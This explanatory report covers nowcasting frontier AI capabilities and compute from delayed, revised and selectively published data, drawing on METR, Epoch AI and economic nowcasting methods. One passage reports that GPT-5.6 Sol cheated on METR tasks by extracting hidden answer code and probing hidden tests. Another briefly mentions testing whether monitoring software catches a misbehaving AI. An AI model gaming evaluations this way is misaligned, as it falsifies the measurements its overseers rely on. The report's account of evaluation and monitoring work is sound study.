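# Estimating current frontier AI capabilities and compute use from partial, delayed data

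## What does it mean to estimate the present state of AI?

Estimating the present state of AI means working out how capable the most advanced AI systems are today and how much computing power (compute) their makers use to build and run them. Outsiders can't look up either one, because AI companies choose which test results to publish, independent testers need time to produce their own, and chip owners seldom disclose exactly what runs on their chips. Researchers therefore estimate both from the data available so far.

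On 30 November 2026, anyone following the news could name the best models on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 early that month, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that both topped the capability ranking of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, but that neither did Epoch's own work tasks to the standard it expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 also took first place, with 65 points, on a rival ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis when it was released, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

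The compute behind these models was much harder to estimate. In September, the largest training run of known size was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The most recent estimate of how many chips the leading companies were using was for December 2025. OpenAI had also just published data on its own models in which an unnamed internal model is ahead of GPT-6.2, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out (thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but the public knew almost nothing else about that model.

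### Nowcasts, forecasts and measurements

Economists call an estimate of this kind a nowcast, a term from meteorology. *Nowcasting* (Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin, 2010) uses it for predictions of the present, the very recent past and the very near future. The paper notes that weather forecasters know today's weather, whereas economists have to estimate the current state of the economy. Its standard example is euro-area GDP, whose first official figure in 2010 appeared six weeks after the quarter ended. Until then, a central bank had to estimate GDP for a quarter that was already over.

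For AI, a slightly narrower meaning that excludes the future works better. A nowcast is an estimate of the present or very recent past, made before the data that would settle it are complete. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025) make the same distinction in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting*. In a nowcast, the event has already happened or is happening, and only the report of it is missing. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published its main result for that model on 4 February 2026. A guess at that result in January 2026 was a nowcast, while a guess that month about the best model of December 2026 was a forecast, because that model did not exist yet.

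Bańbura and colleagues put the idea in one expression. Let y_t be the quantity of interest at time t, and let Ω_v be the data available at date v. The nowcast is then

E[y_t | Ω_v],

the expected value of y_t given those data and nothing later. Ω_v is a vintage: a dataset exactly as it stood on a given date, before later additions and corrections. A vintage goes out of date in two ways. New figures arrive, and old ones change. A change to a published figure after its first publication is a revision.

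Economists can check their GDP nowcasts against the figure the statistical office eventually publishes. For some quantities in AI, no such figure is ever published, so an estimate can stay wrong for years without anyone finding out.

Measuring a model's capabilities, unlike nowcasting them, requires someone to have run the model on a test. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a well-known exam-style benchmark. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Scores then rose slowly to around 90% and stopped improving, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A benchmark like this is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer shows how good they are.

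A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, so that models can be compared even when they took different tests. In one reading from autumn 2026, Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), was 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. METR uses a more tangible measure, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

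None of these scales measures capability itself. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, a unit in which every step would represent the same amount of improvement. If this is right, and the objection is hard to answer, a nowcast of "capability" is really a nowcast of a particular score. It is therefore useful to ask which score is being estimated and whether its value will ever be published.

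### Six quantities

"The state of AI" can refer to at least six different things:

- the best public model, which anyone can use or buy access to;
- the best model that someone independent has measured;
- the best unreleased model, one that works inside a company but is not available to the public;
- the training compute of one model, meaning all the computation that went into training it;
- the installed stock of AI chips, whoever owns them;
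- the compute in use, meaning the part of that stock on which a given AI developer does its work.

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems that exist on a given date, including unreleased ones. The best public model therefore gives only a lower bound on frontier capabilities, and writers who mean only released systems should say "the public frontier."

The best publicly available model and the best measured model differ more often than one might expect. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that when she wrote down her forecasts on 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 had been on sale for a month by then, but METR had not yet published its time horizon, which came to about six hours. A model can also be measured before it is publicly available. In April 2026 Anthropic announced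 Mythos and gave only roughly 50 partner organisations access to it (Big Technology, *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*). METR published a time horizon for an early version on 8 May, so for a while the best measured model was one that most people could not use.

Even public models vary in how available they are. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Paying subscribers get Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

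Including unreleased models can change estimates of how fast AI is progressing, as well as how capable it is. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues from that report that data on public models alone could still be consistent with an unchanged pace apart from one jump, but that the data points for internal models rule this out.

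Two units of AI compute are easy to confuse. Analysts measure training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), which count work done. Training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10^27 FLOP with running an ordinary laptop for 30 million years. Analysts measure chip stocks in H100-equivalents, which describe the capacity for doing work, as kilowatts do on an electricity bill where kilowatt-hours count the energy used. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their speed at 16-bit arithmetic.

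One model's training compute is a poor guide to how many chips its developer has. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in late 2025 that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. He estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and the company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments.

The total stock of chips also doesn't show who uses them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes one quarter to get from sale to operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million. Using world chip sales to measure these three companies' compute could therefore overstate it at least fivefold.

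Chip ownership is also a poor proxy for compute use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, while Google owns a very large number of chips and gives only some of them to Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. For DeepMind, the median is 1.58 million, and the interval is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. The intervals overlap so much that ranking the two companies is close to guessing.

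Even the growth rate of the stock of AI chips depends on how capacity is measured. According to the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI found that the stock's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold. Running agents also requires memory and data transfer, which have improved more in newer chips than raw arithmetic has.

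### Four faults in the data

Data about AI can be late, revised, permanently missing, or published selectively. Each of these problems distorts an estimate differently and needs a different correction.

Late data mostly make present AI look weaker than it is, because benchmark scores and computing fleets have kept growing. Epoch AI published its figures for December 2025 on 9 September 2026. It also estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of the two years before December 2025. If that pace continued, OpenAI's compute at the end of November 2026 was about 3.6 times the December figure. If growth slowed to a tripling per year, in line with OpenAI's planned spending on compute, it was still about 2.7 times that figure. Delay is the easiest of the faults to correct, because we can adjust for it when we know its length and the growth rate.

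Revisions are more likely to mislead, as a week in September 2026 showed. On 3 September the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis had first scored GPT-6 Astra at 61 on its Intelligence Index, level with the older GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A day later Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of the index, which dropped a saturated science test, added harder office work, and gave more weight to questions that it keeps private. On that version Astra scored 55 and Fable 57, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Another version followed within days, and by 9 September Artificial Analysis scored Astra and Fable at 53 and Sol at 47.

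All of that movement came from changes to the index. Someone who compared Astra's 61 with its later 53 would conclude that the model had got worse, and someone who tracked its lead over Sol would see it grow from zero to six points in under a week. Either mistake is easy to make with a spreadsheet that records scores without the version and date, which is the practical reason for keeping vintages.

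Ordinary errors lead to revisions too. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations on 3 March 2026, which may explain why two different time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours and 14.5 hours, circulated that spring.

Some figures are never published. METR's list of recent models without a time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. Companies stopped reporting MMLU once scores stopped rising. Outsiders have to infer facts about training from indirect evidence. The blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* quizzes models on the events of particular days to see where their knowledge thins out, and so to date their training. The blogger says there is little public ground truth to check the answers against. Waiting doesn't fill gaps like these, so any estimate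 has to be based on a related quantity.

Selective publication is the hardest fault to correct because the published numbers may be accurate. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model stepped in. The two models also ran at different effort settings, which alone can decide a ranking. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi notes that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting, but the leading models tie at 62 at the "xhigh" setting. He adds that launch charts are always somewhat selected to flatter the company that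 draws them. Outsiders can allow for this in general, but they cannot know which unflattering results were withheld.

### Who needs a current figure

Regulators need to estimate the present state of AI wherever the law ties duties to training compute. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 was trained with fifty times that much compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a lawmaker who wants to cover only the largest training runs but relies on a two-year-old figure will set the threshold about 25 times too low. If developers don't disclose their training compute, a regulator may not be able to tell which models have crossed the threshold.

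Evaluators need to know roughly how good the next model will be before they build the test for it. METR was falling behind by March 2026. Its suite had 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. Harder tasks are expensive to add. METR pays the programmers who set its human baselines at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. METR did add much longer tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented that update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they added in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

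An outdated estimate of current capabilities skews forecasts, because every extrapolation starts from the present. In January, Cotra started from Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised that to 24 in case the trend had sped up. Opus 4.6 came out in February with a time horizon of about 12 hours. By 5 March, she considered her forecast far too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The new starting point explains only part of that increase, since the same long-run trend from 12 hours in February gives some 35 to 40 hours by December. The rest reflects her view that progress had become faster. The 12-hour estimate was itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

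## How late do evaluation results and hardware data arrive?

Updating an old figure requires knowing how old it is. For AI capabilities, the best public record is the dated list of updates on METR's time horizons page. Comparing that list with the models' release dates gives each model's reporting delay, the time from its release to the publication of its result. METR added fourteen models between August 2025 and May 2026.

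| Model | Released | Added by METR | Delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 6 Aug 2025 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2025 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 3 Feb 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | 19 Nov 2025 | 0 |
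| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 4 Feb 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 20 Feb 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 15 Apr 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 Apr 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 |

The median delay is 15 days and the longest is 77. In the log, GPT-5's result is dated one day before OpenAI launched the model, which amounts to no delay. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears in the log twice, and the table uses the earlier date. The later entry, from 3 February 2026, came five days after METR introduced a larger set of tasks, so it is probably a re-measurement. The delay for Mythos Preview is counted from the date of Anthropic's limited release to partners.

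Delays also grew over the period. METR published the first six of these results within 13 days of each model's release. The eight it added after November 2025 all took at least 15 days, with a median of about 34. Fourteen models are too few to establish a trend, but anyone nowcasting in the spring of 2026 would have done better to assume a delay of five weeks than two weeks.

### Where the weeks go

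Most of an ordinary delay comes from the evaluation procedure METR describes. Staff first set up access to the model and learn how it behaves. For an unreleased model, they must also control who can use it. For an open model, whose files anyone can download, they must find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks. They then try the model on a small practice set and choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. Evaluators call this stage elicitation, and rushing it may make the model look weaker than it is.

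The main test begins only after that. METR runs the model six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in total. In theory these take about a day, but equipment fails, some tasks need repairs, and staff often have to restart runs. Software and human reviewers then search the runs for cheating, and several people check the suspicious ones before METR settles the scores. Staff also check that the model's text limit was high enough, since a model that reaches it may fail a task it could otherwise have completed. METR says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, so the 15 days for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were close to the minimum for a test that starts on launch day.

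Evaluation results published almost as soon as a model launches usually come from work that started before the launch. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Such access can come with conditions. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. So METR's delay depends partly on the company that made the model.

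Checking for cheating has become a larger obstacle. METR (2026) began a time-horizon evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another case, it used its intermediate submissions to work out what was in the hidden tests. R&D World reports that Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, its standard rule, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving those runs out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published its findings on 26 June 2026, but considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

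METR's staff time is also limited, and it gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a risk assessment that drew on the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing whether its monitoring software could catch a misbehaving AI. An 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research followed in the autumn. These projects produced information about unreleased models that a time horizon could not have provided, but they probably left less time for updating the log.

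### Results that never arrive

A table of published results leaves out models that don't have a result yet. On 13 August 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, all released that spring, still had none. Statisticians call such cases censored, because we know only that the delay is longer than the time elapsed so far. Leaving them out makes the typical delay look too short. All three had already gone more than 25 days without a result, so including them raises the median delay from 15 days to 25, no matter when, or whether, their results arrive.

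On 13 August, the log's latest entry was still the one for Mythos Preview, from 8 May. An updated plot appeared on 20 November, 28 weeks after that entry, when Kinniment and colleagues presented METR's new evaluations of public models. Newsroom America reports that the new tasks include more open-ended work, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR's researchers would find useful. No model succeeded at that task. People had to judge the designs, which is slower than having a computer check an answer, so adding such tasks could lengthen future delays.

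METR did publish other evidence in the meantime. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR had 10 business days of access and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a task that used a collection of rated conceptual arguments. Five tasks are far too few for a time horizon, which METR normally bases on more than a hundred. There was therefore no simple way to place the results on the time-horizon chart, and anyone following only that chart would have missed them.

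### Scores that arrive sooner

Developers publish their own results on launch day. For GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi lists OpenAI's scores on nine tests or indices, including one internal to OpenAI. OpenAI chose which comparisons to show, and some additional graphs compared Astra only with other OpenAI models.

Companies sometimes publish less flattering results. In the same week, according to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Such disclosures make launch-day data more useful, but companies still choose which results to publish.

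The ECI is a compromise between speed and independence. Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score once it has results on at least four of 59 benchmarks, so the wait ends when the fourth result arrives. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. Those 14 are mostly older tests, such as MMLU, so the results a developer publishes at launch do little to speed up its model's ECI score.

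Under this rule, a new model can get a score quickly. Hong reports that Astra had joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index less than two weeks after Astra's launch. But the first four results are unlikely to be a random sample of the 59. Results from tests that a computer can run and grade in an afternoon will tend to arrive before results from tests that require long projects or human judges. METR's time horizon is one of the 59, so a new model's ECI score often doesn't include it at first. An early ECI score is best treated as provisional, even if nobody has made a mistake.

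### The hardware calendar

Data on hardware arrive more regularly than test results, but they describe the thing of interest less directly.

| Source | What it shows | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Sales and investment, in dollars | Usually 3 to 5 weeks after the quarter ends |
| Estimates of chip shipments | Chips sold, by type and buyer | After the accounts, often by weeks or months |
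| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling and power equipment | Days to weeks after the satellite passes |
| Estimates of a developer's compute | Chips that one AI company uses | About eight months, for Epoch AI's December 2025 figures |
| Disclosures of training compute | Computation behind one model | Often never |

The age of hardware data depends partly on when companies publish their quarterly accounts. If a cloud company reports its July to September results at the end of October, the figures are already about four weeks old, counting from the end of the quarter. They remain the latest available until the next report, by which time they are about 17 weeks old. The purchases are older still, since the average purchase took place in the middle of the quarter. Nvidia's financial quarters end in late January, April, July and October, so an analyst who combines its sales with Google's spending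 has to account for the difference in quarter dates.

Accounts also report money, so analysts have to work out the number of chips from prices and product mix. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will add another set of regular accounts. These will help show how much the company spends on computing, but it need not disclose how many chips it rents or what it uses them for.

Sales figures that are three months old are enough to estimate how many chips are running now if chips take a quarter to get from sale to operation, as Epoch AI assumes. For example, sales up to the end of September would determine which chips are running at the end of December. Estimating the number of chips sold to date still requires current sales figures. The older figures will not match the number of running chips if power shortages or construction problems leave chips in storage for longer.

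Satellite images can reveal a data centre's capacity before it is in use, because the halls and cooling equipment go up before the chips start running. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days, with pixels ten metres across, and commercial satellites take much sharper pictures. Clouds sometimes hide a site, and the images can't show the chips inside the building.

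Training compute has no such calendar, because companies can announce a model without ever saying how much computation went into it, and many do.

### What a delay costs

Suppose that a quantity grows by a factor g each year and that the latest figure is d years old. Then

present value = old figure × g^d.

A figure that is d years old understates the present value by a factor of g^d, where g is the annual growth factor. If growth is given as a doubling time of T years, the same factor is 2^(d/T).

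METR (2026) estimated that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the trend rose by a factor of 2^(77/131), or about 1.5, in the 77 days between Gemini 3 Pro's launch and the publication of its result. Over the median delay of 15 days, the trend rises by a factor of only 1.08.

Epoch AI found that the total peak 8-bit speed of the world's chip stock grew 2.6-fold a year, so the correction factor for a three-month delay is 2.6^0.25, or about 1.27. The number of AI agents the stock could run grew 4.6-fold a year, which gives a factor of 1.46 for the same delay. Estimates of what individual developers use are much older, so their corrections are larger. For OpenAI's December 2025 figure, the same formula gives a factor of 2.7 to 3.6 by the end of November 2026.

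A figure's age also includes the time since it was published. METR took 31 days to publish a result for Mythos Preview, but on 13 August 2026, 128 days after the model's release, it was still the newest model in METR's log. At a doubling time of 131 days, anyone who treated the log as current was almost one doubling behind. A nowcaster should therefore use the age of the newest measured model in the formula, rather than the time the tester took to publish its result.

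An error in the growth rate matters more when the delay is longer. METR's older task set gave a doubling time of 165 days, while the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses roughly three months for the period since 2024. Over 77 days, these doubling times imply growth by factors of 1.4 and 1.8, which is a tolerable difference. Over a year, they imply factors of about 4.6 and 16.

Some evidence suggests that the growth rate is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats the time humans needed for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is encouraging for anyone using the formula, but the check varied only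 the human times. When METR changed the tasks as well, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, because estimates fell for some older models and rose for some recent ones.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, whereas the frontier moves in jumps. Opus 4.6 went on sale on 5 February 2026, and METR published its time horizon 15 days later. By the formula, that delay would make METR's top figure 8% too low. But Lee notes that Opus 4.6's estimate was twice as long as the previous leader's, so for two weeks the top figure was too low by about half. If no better model had come out, the same delay would have caused no error. The formula works on average over many dates. For any particular date, it helps to check first whether a strong model has come out since the last measurement.

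For an index that rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, an analyst can correct for a delay by adding points rather than multiplying. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the ECI's growth before Opus 4.6 at 15.7 points a year, so the correction for a 77-day delay is about 3.3 points. This correction can also fall short when scores jump. Reading from a chart, the post puts Opus 4.6 at about 153 and Mythos Preview, two months later, at about 161. The old rate would have added fewer than three points over those two months, so an analyst who used it to correct for the delay would still have been about five points too low.

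### Why the top score misleads

The frontier is a maximum, since it depends only on the best systems. Reading it off a list of results introduces two biases, and they pull in opposite directions. Write θ_i for the true capability of model i and e_i for the error in its measurement. Then

frontier = max θ_i, over all models that exist;

top published score = max (θ_i + e_i), over the models that someone has measured.

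Missing models can bias a list's top score down but not up, because adding a model can never lower the maximum. If GPT-5.5, which was missing from METR's log in August, was better than every model listed, the log's top score was too low. Unreleased models have the same effect, and they can stay missing for longer. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

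Measurement errors bias the top score upward, even if the test is unbiased for each model, because choosing the highest score favours models whose errors raised their scores. METR (2026) says that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Suppose three models are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. With 95% error bars of that size, the standard deviation is about half a doubling. The highest of the three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true value, so the leader's measured time horizon is about 35% too long, equivalent to nearly two months of progress at METR's rate.

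Wider error bars increase this bias. With an interval like Opus 4.6's, from 5 to 66 hours, the same calculation overstates the leader by about 70%. In practice the bias is smaller, because METR gives every model much the same tasks, so some of the error is common to all of them and doesn't affect which model ranks first. It is also smaller when one model is far ahead, because chance then explains little of its lead.

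For the ECI, Epoch AI also takes the highest score when a model has several on one benchmark, from different effort settings or hosting companies. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do at its best, since a low effort setting would hide some of its ability. But if two settings are equally good, the rule picks the luckier run, so a model tested at many settings has more chances at a lucky score than a model tested at one.

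The two biases don't reliably cancel out, because they have different causes. Missing models matter most just after a burst of releases, and noise matters most when several measured models have nearly equal scores or when the test is saturated. Both biases could have affected METR's log in August 2026. It lacked at least three recent models, and METR had warned since 8 May that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Adding one doubling for the log's age would have corrected for the missing months of progress, but not for any luck in the highest score.

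## How do other fields estimate the present, and how wrong are they?

Adjusting an old figure for growth takes only that figure and a growth rate, but economists and epidemiologists usually have more to work with. Economists waiting for GDP can use figures for jobs, retail sales and factory orders, which come out sooner. When hospital reports are late, epidemiologists can check how late such reports have been in the past. Both fields have also compared years of nowcasts, or estimates of the present, with the figures that came out later, so we know roughly how wrong those estimates have been.

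### Estimating a level from many series

In a recession, employment, retail sales and industrial production tend to fall together. A dynamic factor model attributes such joint movements to a hidden common factor, roughly the state of the economy, which nobody can observe directly. It consists of two equations:

x(t) = Λf(t) + e(t)

f(t) = Af(t−1) + u(t)

Here x(t) is the list of all the series in month t, and f(t) is the factor. The loadings Λ measure how strongly each series responds to the factor. The term e(t) is the part of each series unrelated to the factor, such as the effect of a strike in one industry or a sampling error. Each month's factor is a fraction A of the previous month's value plus a new component, u(t).

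*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes a working version of the model with 35 series and five factors. One factor affects every series, and the others affect groups such as surveys or labour data. GDP is one of the 35 series, but it is quarterly while most of the others are monthly. The model therefore treats a quarter's GDP growth as an average of growth in five months, weighted 1:2:3:2:1. The largest weight falls on the first month of the quarter. Two of the five months belong to the previous quarter, which helps the nowcaster because they are over before the quarter begins.

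The Kalman filter is the procedure that estimates the factor as data come in. It alternates between predicting and updating. Suppose last month's estimate was 0.5, on a scale where 0 is average growth, and A is 0.8. The prediction for this month is then 0.4. The filter also tracks the variance of this prediction, P, as a measure of its uncertainty. When a series with loading λ arrives, the filter compares the reading with the one the model predicted, λ × 0.4, and moves the estimate by a share of the difference:

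new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − predicted reading)

K = Pλ / (λ²P + R)

R is the variance of the noise in that series. Suppose P and λ are both 1 and the reading is 1.2, which is 0.8 above the prediction of 0.4. If the series is noisy, with R = 3, then K is 0.25 and the estimate rises to 0.6. If the series is precise, with R = 0.25, then K is 0.8 and the estimate rises to 1.04. A reading of 0.4 would have left the estimate unchanged in both cases, but the estimate's variance would still have fallen, to 0.75 with the noisy series and 0.2 with the precise one.

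A data release therefore changes the estimate only to the extent that it differs from the model's prediction, and good news can lower a nowcast if it is less good than predicted. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) contains a typical calculation. The nowcast of GDP growth was 1.31% before the release of retail sales figures on 1 April 2019. The model had predicted that February's sales would rise 0.043%, but they fell 0.199%. This surprise of −0.242 percentage points, multiplied by the weight of 0.125 on retail sales, lowered the nowcast by 0.03 percentage points.

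Working with surprises also prevents the double counting that simply averaging all the indicators would cause. If two surveys contain much the same information, the first to arrive changes the model's prediction for the second, so the second brings little surprise and has little effect on the estimate.

The series also end on different dates. At the start of April, a survey of manufacturers may already cover March while retail sales data end in February. Economists call this a ragged edge. The Kalman filter handles it by skipping the update for any series that has no reading yet. It then keeps its prediction, with a larger variance than if the reading had been available.

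GDPNow, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's nowcast, makes less use of the hidden factor. It splits GDP into 13 components and imitates how the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that produces the official GDP figures, calculates them. It predicts many of the components with bridge equations, which are regressions on related monthly figures that come out earlier. It uses the factor only to fill in monthly figures that are still missing. This approach requires knowing how the official figure is calculated, whereas a factor model needs only data series that move with GDP.

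### The record on GDP

Both nowcasts predict the BEA's first estimate, which normally comes out about a month after the quarter ends. US growth figures are annual rates, which show how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. A one-percentage-point error in the annual rate is therefore an error of only about a quarter of a percent in the quarter's output.

The Atlanta Fed's web page *GDPNow* (2026) compares the model's last nowcast before each GDP release with the BEA's first estimate. Over the 56 quarters from the third quarter of 2011 to the second quarter of 2025, the average absolute error was 0.77 percentage points. The root-mean-squared error was 1.17 points. This measure gives more weight to large misses, so the gap between the two suggests that a few quarters had very large errors.

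Most of those quarters fall in the pandemic. *An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic* (Higgins and McTier, 2022) found that the model's average absolute error was about 0.5 points in the five and a half years before the pandemic and 1.9 points from then until early 2022. Economists answering a Wall Street Journal survey had average errors of 0.5 and 1.7 points over the same periods. These results don't show that the model is more accurate than professional forecasters, so its advantage is that it is updated frequently. The Atlanta Fed says much the same.

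In April 2022, GDPNow estimated first-quarter GDP growth at 0.4% the day before the BEA reported a fall of 1.4%. Most of that error came from exports and imports. The model's nowcast of final private domestic sales, which exclude trade, inventories and government spending, was only 0.3 percentage points too low. Higgins and McTier found that two of GDPNow's relatively accurate nowcasts in 2021 were accurate largely because errors in different components cancelled out. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the component estimates were accurate.

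For the New York Fed's model, Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed the nowcasts it would have produced since 2006, using the data vintages available at each date. Converted from mean squared errors into percentage points, the typical errors against the BEA's first estimate were:

| Quarters | Two months before release | One month before | One day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006:Q2 to 2019:Q4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
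| 2020:Q4 to 2023:Q1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Before the pandemic, two months of new data reduced the typical error by about a quarter. Afterwards, the last month of data didn't reduce it at all. But the later period has only ten quarters, and the first quarter of 2022 accounts for about 40% of the total squared error. The final nowcast for that quarter was 4.1%, while the BEA's first figure was −1.4%.

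These results probably overstate the model's accuracy. The test used data available at the time, but the economists designed the model in 2023, knowing what had happened. One of its five factors operates only from March to September 2020, and nobody would have included it in 2019. The older version, which the New York Fed was publishing during the pandemic, handled the pandemic data so poorly that the bank suspended it in September 2021.

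Even with this hindsight, the reconstructed nowcast for the second quarter of 2020 fell to −143.1% when the April employment figures came in. GDP can't shrink by more than 100%, even at an annual rate, but a linear model doesn't have that limit. By the day before the release, the nowcast had recovered to −36.4%, against a first official figure of −32.9%. The error of 3.5 points was larger than the full width of the model's 68% interval, which was 2.8 points at the end of the quarter. The intervals barely reflected how unusual the situation was. The largest final error came a quarter later, when the model estimated 24.9% and the BEA reported 33.1%.

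A model may be most useful in a crisis even if its errors are larger then, because simpler methods do even worse. Siliverstovs (2021) compared the New York Fed's earlier model with a rule that always predicts average past growth. In expansions, the model was at best about as good as the rule. In recessions, its mean squared error was about 90% lower than the rule's, which makes its typical error about two-thirds lower. Nowcasting GDP helps mostly in the few quarters when the economy departs from its usual path, and an average over calm years can easily hide that benefit.

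### When the official figure changes too

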